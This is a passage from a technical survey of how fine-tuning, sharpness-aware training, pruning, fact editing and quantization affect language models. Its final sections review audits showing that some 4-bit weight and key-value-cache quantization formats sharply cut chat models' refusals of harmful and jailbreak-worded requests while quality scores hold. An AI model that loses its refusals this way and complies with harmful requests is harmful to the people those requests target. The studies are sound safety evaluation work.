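Rescaling raises the sharpness fifty-fold. This increase is irrelevant to how well the network performs as it stands, but the rescaled network is more fragile when its weights are changed by a fixed amount. The objection is therefore weaker for sensitivity than for generalization.

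The type of weight change still matters. Rounding error is proportional to the largest weight in a group, so it behaves more like the 10% change, and rescaling a whole layer does not alter the error relative to the weights. A fine-tuning step with Adam is closer to the fixed change, because its size depends mostly on the learning rate rather than the size of the weight. If the weights have grown or shrunk between two checkpoints, comparing their sharpness can therefore mislead about which is more sensitive to quantization.

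Rofin and colleagues added noise of the same size to every weight, so this problem could affect their estimates. Watts and colleagues scaled the noise in their tests to the size of each weight matrix, which largely avoids the problem, and still found the greatest sensitivity at high token counts. Direct measurements of the loss after quantization or fine-tuning do not depend on any definition of sharpness.

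Rescaling can make sharpness arbitrarily high but not arbitrarily low. In the example, all weights that give the correct output have a sharpness of at least 4. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) proves a similar lower bound for networks made only of matrix multiplications, where sharpness can also be arbitrarily high.

### Why sharper models forget more during fine-tuning

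Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 at a lower learning rate preserves more of their general ability, even when they fit the new data equally well.

This result is evidence against explaining the forgetting by capacity alone. A small model might forget more after long pre-training because it has no spare capacity and must overwrite something to learn the new task. If capacity were the only cause, models that fit the new data equally well should forget about the same amount whatever the learning rate.

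The group compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. At each layer, they found the main directions in which the activations vary and averaged the angles between the old directions and the new ones. The average is zero if nothing has changed. At the same fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. For Gemma 3, the angles closely matched a separate measure based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable features.

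They then examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, when most of the gap between learning rates appears. Longer steps rotate the activations roughly in proportion to their length, but they reduce the loss less than proportionally because they start to overshoot. Large steps therefore rotate the activations more per unit of loss reduction.

High curvature has a similar effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a step of size *s* rotates the activations by *s* and reduces the fine-tuning loss by *s* − ½*hs*², where *h* is the curvature.

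| Step size | Curvature | Loss removed | Rotation | Rotation per unit of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The extra curvature doubles the rotation needed for the same progress when steps are large, but barely matters when they are small. When Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from later, sharper checkpoints of OLMo 1, they saw the same pattern as when they raised it. Steps overshot more often, and the activations also rotated faster for a given step size.

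The same effect appeared in a diagonal linear network, a toy model in which each feature's strength is the product of two weights. The network started with a set of pre-trained features, and the new task needed only some of them, along with some new ones. There were fewer training examples than features, so many combinations of strengths fitted the data perfectly. The network fitted the data equally well with small or large steps, but it kept most of the old features that the task did not use when the steps were small and lost a large share of them when the steps were large. In two runs at the same learning rate, the network that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

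This account fits SmolLM3, whose sharpness rose and forgetting jumped when its pre-training learning rate began to fall. However, every fine-tuning run across checkpoints lasted only 500 steps at a fixed learning rate. A developer who lowered that rate for the sharper checkpoints would see less forgetting.

### Training for flatness

If curvature causes the damage, a developer can try to reduce it during pre-training. Sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, does this by looking for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

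minimize over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), for any ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

Finding the worst neighbour exactly would be too expensive, so each training step approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill along this gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

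SAM computes two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. Watts and colleagues used SAM with ρ = 0.05 to train models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, and compared them with models trained using AdamW.

In the 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, SAM cut forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on StarCoder, a code dataset. The loss on web text rose by about 0.1 instead of 0.5, although the models trained with and without SAM learned the code equally well. The benefit was smallest for Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that is probably closer to the pre-training text. SAM's advantage grew with the number of pre-training tokens. At 800 tokens per parameter, it was larger in the 60- and 150-million-parameter models than in the 20-million-parameter model.

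SAM models forgot less than standard models with equal pre-training loss. Matching the loss matters because SAM models had a similar or slightly higher loss before fine-tuning, so they might have forgotten less simply because SAM trains more slowly and stops the model before it becomes fragile. On code, math and music data, SAM models also kept improving up to the highest token count in the study, without the reversal that occurs with standard training. The reversal may still occur at higher token counts.

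SAM also reduced the damage caused by 4-bit quantization, from 0.14 to 0.08 at 24 billion tokens and by a factor of two to three at the highest token counts.

Higher peak learning rates and shorter decays had similar benefits without the extra computation. Models fine-tuned on code did best when the learning rate had been lowered over only the last 5% of pre-training, the shortest decay tested, even though a 20% decay gave the best base model.

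Because of the role of the decay, the group trained with AdamW through the constant phase and switched to SAM only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate fell. This added about 10% to the training compute, compared with 100% for using SAM throughout, and kept much of the benefit.

### A test on OLMo 2 1B

To test this at a larger scale, Watts and colleagues took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B trained on 4 trillion tokens and ran the final 50 billion tokens of training twice, once with AdamW and once with SAM. SAM doubled the compute for each step, but this added little to the total because it was used for only about 1% of all the training tokens.

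Before any modification, the SAM model averaged 42.9 across ten benchmarks and the AdamW model averaged 43.2. The group then fine-tuned both on four datasets, matched them on fine-tuning loss, and measured how far each model's average fell below 43.2.

| Modification | Reduction in lost performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| MetaMath (math problems) | 31% |
| StackMathQA (math questions from online forums) | 22% |
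| Tülu 3 (instructions) | 35% |
| MusicPile (music) | None |
| 4-bit quantization | 40% |

The group could not explain why SAM did not help on MusicPile, where it had been especially effective in the small models.

The quantization result depends heavily on one benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, quantization cut the AdamW model's score from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model's from 42.5 to 35.2. GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of the SAM model's lead after quantization. Without it, the 40% reduction falls to about 17%. Solving a math problem takes many steps, and one error can ruin the answer, so GSM8K may show damage that multiple-choice tests miss. But a single benchmark, with one training run per method, is weak evidence for how large the benefit is.

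### Where the curvature estimate becomes loose

Fine-tuning may move the weights too far for the second-order expansion to hold. Watts and colleagues checked this in their 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code by comparing ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the actual change in the weights, with the measured rise in loss.

The estimate was usually too high, so it is a rough upper bound on forgetting. It was close for models with fewer pre-training tokens and for low fine-tuning learning rates, and less accurate for AdamW than for SAM. The simple theory is least accurate for heavily overtrained models fine-tuned at high learning rates, where forgetting is most severe.

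The sign of the effect still matched. Curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with the number of pre-training tokens, and it rose more slowly with SAM. Higher peak learning rates in pre-training also lowered the curvature. This supports the view that SAM works by flattening the loss along the fine-tuning direction, although that direction depends on the base model and the fine-tuning data.

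The increase with token count has another possible cause. The group chose the peak learning rate that gave the best base model at each token count, and that rate fell as training got longer:

| Pre-training tokens | Peak learning rate, 60-million-parameter model |
|---|---|
| 12 and 24 billion | 0.001 |
| 48 and 96 billion | 0.0006 |
| 192 billion | 0.0003 |

The runs with a short decay used the same rates. Since lower peak rates make a model more sensitive, some of the growth attributed to extra tokens probably comes from the lower rates. These runs are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that token count has a separate effect. A developer who tunes the peak rate in the usual way would still end up with a more sensitive model. The comparison between SAM and AdamW does not have this problem, because both used the same rates.

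### Other ways to reduce the damage

The simplest option is to skip learning-rate decay, which Yano and colleagues tested in models with a separate mid-training stage. Many developers add this stage after pre-training to train the model on selected, higher-quality data. If the learning rate is constant during pre-training, lowering it in mid-training gives the best model at the end of that stage. After fine-tuning, however, models whose rate was not lowered in either stage scored higher, by 0.8 points with 1 billion parameters and 2.5 points with 8 billion. A developer who publishes only a base model has little reason to skip the decay, since people would compare the model with other base models before fine-tuning. Averaging checkpoints recovers some of the quality lost by skipping the decay.

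Weight decay also involves a trade-off between pre-training loss and performance after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. The study measured how well models learned new tasks, not how much they forgot. One of the tasks was safety training, but the results do not show whether that training would survive later changes to the weights.

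Weight decay probably doesn't work by changing the stability limit. The formula that Kalra and colleagues derive for Adam subtracts the weight decay setting from 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, that means subtracting 0.1 from about 6,667. Han and colleagues instead found that weight decay reduces overfitting and makes a model's internal representations easier to separate.

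Developers can also limit the damage during fine-tuning by mixing in pre-training text. Kalra and colleagues measured how steeply different losses rose as OLMo 2 7B took a training step on a mixture of math and web text. When the mixture was mostly math, the curvature of the web-text loss was about ten times that of the other losses. Adding web text lowered this curvature, and they estimated that about 70% web text would allow the largest safe step. In training runs of 1 billion tokens, about 60% gave the best balance between math and general knowledge. Math scores were highest with little web text and a high learning rate, but general knowledge suffered.

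Versions of SAM that need less compute may make it practical for whole training runs. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, combine SAM with the Muon optimizer and reuse the previous step's gradient to choose the uphill direction, so the entire run needs only one more gradient than ordinary training. They tested the method for 4-bit quantization and for forgetting on small models, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia.

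## Are longer-trained models harder to prune and to edit?

Longer-trained models may be harder to prune, but the evidence is indirect. Pruning half the weights damages Llama 3 models more than Llama 2 models. In another comparison, a model trained on 200 billion tokens lost less accuracy when pruned than Meta's model of the same design, which was trained on about 15 trillion. In both cases, the models differ in more than token count. For editing, the closest evidence is that later OLMo checkpoints learn new facts less well during further training.

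Neither Springer and colleagues nor Watts and colleagues pruned or edited their models, though Watts and colleagues used random noise to stand in for fact-editing methods. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) scored the importance of parts of the network in ten OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, trained on about 1 billion to 4 trillion tokens, but its pruning results appear to cover only the final model.

### How pruning methods choose weights

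Magnitude pruning is a simple method that removes the weights closest to zero. It ignores the inputs that those weights multiply, so it can remove a small weight that has a large effect.

Wanda, a widely used newer method, takes the inputs into account. It runs sample text through the model and scores each weight by its absolute value times the size of its input over the sample. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, show where this score comes from. If W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i, and X_j lists the values of input j over the sample, deleting the weight changes the output by −W_ij·X_j. The squared error is therefore

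W_ij² · ‖X_j‖²,

which is the square of Wanda's score. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output.

Take the four weights from the earlier rounding example, and suppose that their inputs have the sizes shown here:

| Weight | Input size | Wanda score | Squared output error if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.096 |
| −0.12 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.360 |
| 0.07 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.020 |
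| −0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

To remove half the weights, magnitude pruning deletes −0.12 and 0.07, while Wanda deletes 0.07 and −0.50. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the total squared error is 0.38 for magnitude pruning and 0.03 for Wanda. Yet Wanda moves the weights much further, by a squared distance of 0.255 compared with 0.019 for magnitude pruning. More generally, according to *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), magnitude pruning minimizes the change in the weights, which is the wrong objective unless all inputs are uncorrelated and equally large.

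SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes, much as GPTQ does when rounding. Both methods can remove any half of the weights, or follow a 2:4 pattern that removes two of every four neighbouring weights. Some graphics chips run the 2:4 pattern faster, but it usually does more damage because it restricts which weights can be removed.

Preserving each layer's output does not guarantee a good model. Ilin and Richtárik modified the pruning method Wanda to better preserve the interaction between two sets of attention weights. The change reduced the error in that interaction but gave Llama-3.1-70B much higher perplexity than ordinary Wanda did.

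### Llama 2 and Llama 3 with half their weights removed

*Thanos* (2025) reports perplexity on Wikipedia articles before and after several methods removed half of each model's weights. The table gives these results as rises in loss. One of the models is TinyLlama, a small model with Llama 2's architecture and vocabulary, trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
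|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | about 290 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-70B | about 30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | about 2,700 | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | about 1,900 | 3.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-70B | about 210 | 1.93 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both Llama 3 models lost more performance than the Llama 2 models of similar size with every pruning method. Magnitude pruning raised Llama-3-8B's perplexity from 6 to 205, which left it barely usable.

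But tokens per parameter does not explain the order. TinyLlama has the highest ratio but lost less than either Llama 3 model. Llama-3-70B has about a ninth of Llama-3-8B's ratio, yet lost more with SparseGPT and Wanda. Total training tokens fit those two columns better, but with only two model families and TinyLlama to compare, the effect of token count is hard to separate from the effects of the new data, vocabulary and training recipe that came with Llama 3.

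The large loss for Llama-3-70B may also be partly due to the test. The model's original perplexity of 2.85 is so low that it may have memorized some of the articles, and pruning could erase that text from its memory without doing as much harm elsewhere. Across seven benchmarks, SparseGPT lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 2.2 points and Llama-3-8B's by 4.4. The corresponding Llama 2 models lost 0.6 and 2.8 points, so Llama 3 still lost more at both sizes.

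*GPTailor* (2025) found a similar difference when removing layers. It attributed this to Llama 3's longer training packing knowledge more densely into the model, but did not test that explanation.

### One architecture, two amounts of training

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a closer comparison in *Small LLMs*, which examines whether pruning a large model is better than training a small one from scratch. They trained their own version of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter, and pruned both this version and Meta's release. The two models have the same architecture and vocabulary, which avoids two of the problems with comparing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

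The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after pruning, with no retraining. FLAP removes channels and attention heads, and the method from *Sheared LLaMA* (2023) learns which layers, heads and channels to remove.

| Pruning method, 50% removed | 200-billion-token model | Meta's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 74.0% |
| Wanda, any weights | 64.3% | 67.0% |
| SparseGPT, any weights | 65.4% | 67.5% |
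| Wanda, 2:4 | 56.0% | 55.3% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 60.9% | 59.4% |
| Sheared LLaMA | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| FLAP | 48.6% | 42.3% |

With all six methods, Meta's model lost more accuracy than the model trained on far less text. With the four more damaging methods, it also ended up less accurate. This resembles catastrophic overtraining, where extra training starts to make the final model worse sooner if the change to the weights is larger. Two other methods, from the Minitron family, left both models fairly close to random guessing, and each model scored higher with one of them.

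The perplexity results are less consistent. On Wikipedia articles, SparseGPT without a fixed pattern raised the loss more in Meta's model (0.42) than in the other (0.28), while Wanda raised it slightly less in Meta's model (0.47 versus 0.51). On general web text, the difference with Wanda was larger (0.45 versus 0.67). Meta's model had the lower perplexity after all four Wanda and SparseGPT treatments, so the reversal in accuracy did not appear in the loss.

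The less-trained model's accuracy advantage also disappeared with retraining. After FLAP pruning and 10 billion tokens of further training, Meta's model scored 66.3% and the less-trained model scored 64.4%. A developer who can retrain a pruned model would still do better to start from Meta's.

Xu and colleagues used different training data from Meta, so token count is not the only possible cause of these differences. They also lowered the learning rate only to a tenth of its peak, and the final learning rate affects sensitivity to quantization. Each model comes from a single training run.

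### Retraining costs and scaling laws

Token count may also affect how much retraining a pruned model needs. In *CAST*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) converted three Llama models to the 2:4 pattern during further training. They measured the loss after different amounts of training and extrapolated to the point where the pruned model would match the original.

| Model | Original tokens per parameter | Estimated tokens to recover | Share of original training |
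|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | about 150 | 56 billion | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | about 290 | 95 billion | 4.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | about 1,900 | 1,211 billion | 8.1% |

The group calls the relationship between tokens per parameter and the retraining needed approximately linear, but three models are too few to establish its shape. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3-8B, tokens per parameter rise by a factor of 6.6 and the estimated retraining by a factor of 12.7. The Llama 3 estimate is 30 times the length of the study's longest run, which was 40 billion tokens. All three models were retrained on the same public data, which may be better than Llama 2's original data but not better than Llama 3's. That would make Llama 2 easier to restore regardless of its token count. Benchmark accuracy did not follow the same trend.

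Published scaling laws for pruning do not settle the question. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, model performance after pruning as

L = L₀ · P₀ · (1 − r)^α,

where L₀ is the original score, r is the share removed, and P₀ and α are fitted constants. The formula has no term for pre-training tokens. It shows instead how much the choice of test matters: with the fitted constants, removing half the model leaves about 82% of the original score on reasoning tasks but only 27% on question answering.

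One group found that Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini, both recent small models, degraded faster than larger and older ones, and attributes this to less spare capacity. But Meta made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning and retraining a larger Llama, so it had already lost some of its spare capacity before the experiments.

Other laws do include token count, but for models that are sparse during training. In *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), the loss of such a model is

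L = A · F(S) · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E,

where S is the share of weights set to zero and F(0) = 1. Subtracting the loss at S = 0 leaves A · (F(S) − 1) · N^(−α), which doesn't contain D. The penalty for sparsity therefore stays the same however many tokens the model is trained on. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) even finds that the best level of sparsity rises with longer training. These results do not contradict the Llama comparisons, because a model that trains with missing weights can adapt to them, just as quantization-aware training lets a model adapt to rounding. A third formula, from *P² Law* (2024), describes how pruned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models recover during retraining.

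### Editing single facts

The best-known editing methods treat part of the network as a store of facts. In each feed-forward layer, a matrix W turns an input vector k, which might represent the Eiffel Tower, into an output vector v that carries information about it. ROME, introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues in 2022, chooses a layer and computes the output v* that would make the model produce the new fact. It then changes W so that the subject's input k* produces v*, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. This change is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. MEMIT, from some of the same researchers, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers.

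An edit still affects other inputs. If C describes how inputs to the layer vary and overlap in ordinary text, another input k receives this fraction of the edit:

(k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and all inputs have length 1, the fraction is the overlap between the two inputs. A subject with an overlap of 0.1 gets a tenth of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower.

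A single edit usually does little harm, but the harm from repeated edits accumulates. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used ROME and MEMIT to make many edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The models gradually forgot earlier edits and lost general ability, then collapsed abruptly. Gupta and colleagues later traced sudden collapses with ROME to a detail of its implementation and found that a corrected version avoided them, so abrupt collapse does not always mean that the model is fragile. These experiments did not vary the amount of pre-training, so they don't show whether longer-trained models are harder to edit.

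Kim, Lee and colleagues, in a paper presented at ICLR in 2025, tested how well OLMo checkpoints of different ages learn new facts. They treated a feed-forward layer as a set of memory vectors, each weighted by how strongly the current text activates it. They averaged these weights over many texts, scaled them to sum to 1, and computed their entropy:

−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The paper calls this knowledge entropy. It is 1.39 when four vectors are equally active, and falls to 0.59 when one accounts for 85% of the activity and the other three for 5% each.

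Knowledge entropy fell during pre-training, so the models came to rely on fewer of their memory vectors. The group then trained the checkpoints further on text containing invented facts. Later checkpoints learned fewer of these facts and forgot more of what they had learned. To test whether relying on fewer vectors was a cause, the group increased the activity of little-used vectors in a late checkpoint, which improved both learning and retention.

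That intervention makes the result more than a correlation between entropy and learning. It does not show that extra tokens reduced the entropy, because OLMo's learning rate also fell throughout pre-training. The models learned the new facts through ordinary training on text, which changes weights throughout the model. ROME calculates the required weight change directly, so an edit could succeed even in a checkpoint that learns slowly from text. Damage to other facts would be the more likely problem, if many of them depend on the same few vectors.

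### Why the three operations may differ

Quantization, pruning and editing change the weights in different ways, so evidence about one may not carry over to the others.

| | Quantization | Pruning | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | Nearly all | A chosen share, often half | One matrix or a few |
| Size of change | At most half the rounding scale | The whole value of each removed weight | Whatever the new fact requires |
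| Direction of change | Close to random with simple rounding | Set by the pruning score | Set by the subject and the new fact |

In the example with four weights, 4-bit rounding moves the weights by a squared distance of 0.0011. The squared distance is 17 times as large for magnitude pruning and about 230 times as large for Wanda. The second-order estimate of damage from curvature is therefore less reliable for pruning than for quantization.

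Unlike simple rounding, pruning can also avoid the weights that matter most. *Supernodes and Halos* found that in a typical layer of the final OLMo 2 7B model, 1% of the feed-forward channels accounted for about 72% of estimated importance to the loss. Removing half the channels raised perplexity from 6 to about 15 with methods that considered the inputs, to 134 with magnitude pruning, and to well over 1,000 with random removal. If longer training concentrates a model's abilities in fewer channels, as the fall in knowledge entropy suggests, it could make careless pruning more harmful but careful pruning easier. This is an inference, and the Llama results give it little support, since Llama 3 also lost more with the more careful methods, Wanda and SparseGPT.

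The noise tests by Watts and colleagues are only a rough guide to the side effects of an edit, because they reflect average curvature across all directions, while an edit changes the weights along very few. They also cannot show whether an edit would succeed, because noise is not aimed at a specific change in the model's behaviour.

None of these studies pruned or edited checkpoints from one training run while varying the token count and learning rate separately. The public SmolLM3 checkpoints would allow part of this test. Researchers could take checkpoints from before and after the learning rate fell, then prune them with Wanda or insert the same facts into each with MEMIT. A jump in damage when the learning rate fell would match the results for quantization and fine-tuning, while a steady rise over the preceding 10 trillion tokens would suggest that token count has its own effect.

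## What does quantization do to a model's refusals?

Four-bit quantization can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, more often or about as often as before. The size and direction of the change vary between audits, partly because they test different models and count refusals differently. In the most closely controlled experiment, on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, whether a model refused more or less often depended on the exact pattern of the rounding error, and the rise in loss did not predict which would happen. Below 4 bits, models more often lose much of their safety behaviour.

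### Audits that disagree

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized versions of four models. They used four methods that round weights after training and two that train with rounding, and scored the results on four safety benchmarks, one of which was their own set of 1,067 difficult questions. Both kinds of method could weaken safety behaviour, and no method was consistently the safest. In an earlier version of the study, the ranking of methods reversed between models. At 4 bits, QUIK preserved safety well in Llama-3.1-8B but was the worst method for Mistral-7B, where AWQ was the best.

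*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Many of the combinations used GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A language model judged whether each reply refused the request. For each format, the table gives the largest change in any model's refusal rate, in either direction.

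| Format | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8 bits (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 points |
| GGUF, 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 points |
| GGUF, 3 bits (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 points |
| GGUF, 2 bits (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 51.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 56.8 points |

At 4 bits, the largest change ranged from under 3 points to 57, depending on the format. Kadadekar also found nine cases in which refusals fell by more than 10 points while a standard measure of text quality improved or stayed within 2 points. In the most extreme case, a GPTQ version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, direct refusals fell by 68 points and the quality score rose by 8. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved that version.

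The scoring method can affect the measured refusal rate as much as the quantization format does. For one 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, a phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and all nine cases held up under its labels. No human checked the labels.

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across six settings that changed how the models sample words, 4-bit AWQ quantization raised compliance with harmful requests by 4 to 17 points in Llama-2-7B-Chat and by 6 to 8 points in Gemma-7B. Compliance rose nearly as much in the 8-bit versions, although 8-bit rounding errors are about 18 times smaller, so something besides rounding may have contributed. The paper also gives compliance rates for Llama 2 of 0.3% before quantization and 42.4% after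 4-bit AWQ, but these aren't directly comparable. The first was measured with the model's default settings and the second with changed sampling settings, under which the original model already complied with 25.1% of requests.

Results are more consistent at very low precision. *QuantiBias* (2026) tests whether models rebut a stereotype when a request assumes one. Down to 4 bits per weight, the rebuttal rate stayed within about 4 points of the original model's. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in every version. Some of that drop came from general breakdown, as the lowest-precision Qwen models often just repeated the request.

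### Quantizing the key-value cache

Engineers can also quantize the key-value cache, where a model keeps intermediate results for the text it has already read. This leaves the weights at 16 bits but adds rounding noise to the model's calculations, much as quantizing the weights does. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested cache quantization on eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 1,894 requests. Of the requests each original model refused, they measured the share it complied with after its cache was quantized.

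The models lost their refusals at very different precisions. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 90% of its refusals and Mistral-7B lost 15%. Gemma-2-9B lost less than 1% at 3 bits but 92% at 2 bits. Perplexity did not reliably track these losses. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, despite the 15% loss, while Llama 3.1 reached a perplexity of 31 at 3 bits and lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Even at 8 bits, one floating-point cache format in a widely used server program made Qwen comply with 30% of the requests it had previously refused.

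The figure for Mistral-7B overstates the net change because it counts only flips from refusal to compliance. The model's overall refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. If 15.2% of the original refusals became compliance, that is 9.6% of all requests, so another 8.4% must have flipped the other way. The losses of around 90% in Qwen and Gemma are too large to explain this way.

### Changed answers and changed rates

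Quantization can change a model's individual answers while barely changing its average score. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) shows this in reward models, which score responses during preference training. In one 3-billion-parameter reward model, 4-bit quantization reversed 2.7% of its choices between two responses but changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The paper treats quantization as random noise on the margin, the gap between the scores of the two responses. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the original margin is m, the chance that the choice reverses is

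Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin equal to one standard deviation gives a 16% chance of reversal, and a margin of two gives 2.3%. In 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of all reversals came from choices with margins below two standard deviations.

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks*, instead describe a systematic effect. They tested 16 language models and found that quantization shrinks margins roughly in proportion:

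m′ ≈ c·m + b, with c usually below 1.

Shrinking the margin cannot by itself reverse a decision, since a positive margin multiplied by 0.8 is still positive. A reversal requires a negative offset b or random scatter around the line. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) fitted the same formula to a small model built to make single decisions. At 4 bits, c was 1.01, b was −0.43 and the scatter had a standard deviation of 1.30. With these values, the formula predicted that 4.2% of decisions would change, and 5.4% did.

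Neither account shows whether a model's refusal rate will rise or fall. That depends on whether quantization pushes borderline requests mostly towards refusal, mostly towards compliance, or equally in both directions.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

The closest study of that question is *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026). Kaya quantized Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in several formats. The main format rounds each weight to the nearest 4-bit value, in groups of 64. Kaya gave the original and quantized versions the same requests, and fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data.

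The tests had two settings. In the first, the reply already began as if the model had agreed to a harmful request, and the test checked whether the model continued. In the second, the model received harmful requests worded to get past its refusals and wrote the whole reply itself. A 14-billion-parameter language model judged whether each reply complied with the request.

Kaya first measured how much the results vary under a weight change that should hardly matter. Converting the models to 8 bits left their loss almost unchanged. Yet in the first setting, only 7 to 35% of the replies were identical to the originals, and the judge's label changed for 3 to 10% of requests. Labels changed in both directions, so the overall rate moved by about 1 point or less. A changed label on one request is therefore no evidence that quantization weakened a model's refusals.

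The next table shows how 4-bit quantization changed the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled, in percentage points.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun (562 requests) | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |
| Model writes the whole reply (400 requests) | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18% to 24% in the first setting, and Llama-3.2-3B fell from 45% to 35% in the second. Quantization made one model more compliant and the other less.

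Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreak attempts, so it did not get better at recognising harm. Its refusal of ordinary harmless requests barely changed. A general decline in ability is an equally poor explanation, because Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest rise in loss of the three models but the largest change in behaviour.

Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies by hand, without seeing which version had produced each reply. The increase in Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points by these labels (95% interval 6 to 33), compared with 6.2 points according to the judge. The two sets of labels often differed on replies that had just begun to comply when they reached the 128-token limit. Both show an increase, but its size is uncertain. Kaya was the only human labeller and covered only the first setting.

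### Shuffling, mirroring and scaling the rounding error

A 4-bit model might behave differently because any change of that size would have the same effect, or because of the particular errors that rounding produces. To tell these apart, Kaya computed the rounding error of every weight and built 16-bit models with altered versions of it:

- The mirrored version reverses the sign of every error, so a weight that rounding had raised by 0.02 falls by 0.02.
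- Three shuffled versions keep the same errors but rearrange them within each group of 64 weights.
- Three versions replace the errors with random noise of the same overall size.
- Two scaled versions use half and twice the real error.

Adding the unaltered error to the 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points, so the construction works. The table shows the changes in each model's compliance in the setting where its compliance had shifted.

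| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Mean of the six shuffled and random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

On average, the shuffled and random versions of the rounding error hardly changed either model. Reversing the real error reversed the direction of the estimated shift in each model, although neither reversed result differs clearly from zero on its own. Kaya concludes that both shifts come from the specific rounding error rather than from a general tendency of each model.

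Individual versions varied a good deal around the average. In Llama-3.2-3B, one random version raised compliance by 6.5 points and one shuffled version lowered it by 7.3. The average shift across the three shuffled versions was almost half the real shift, so part of the effect in that model may not depend on which weight received which error. Six random versions per model give only a rough estimate of the typical effect of a change this size.

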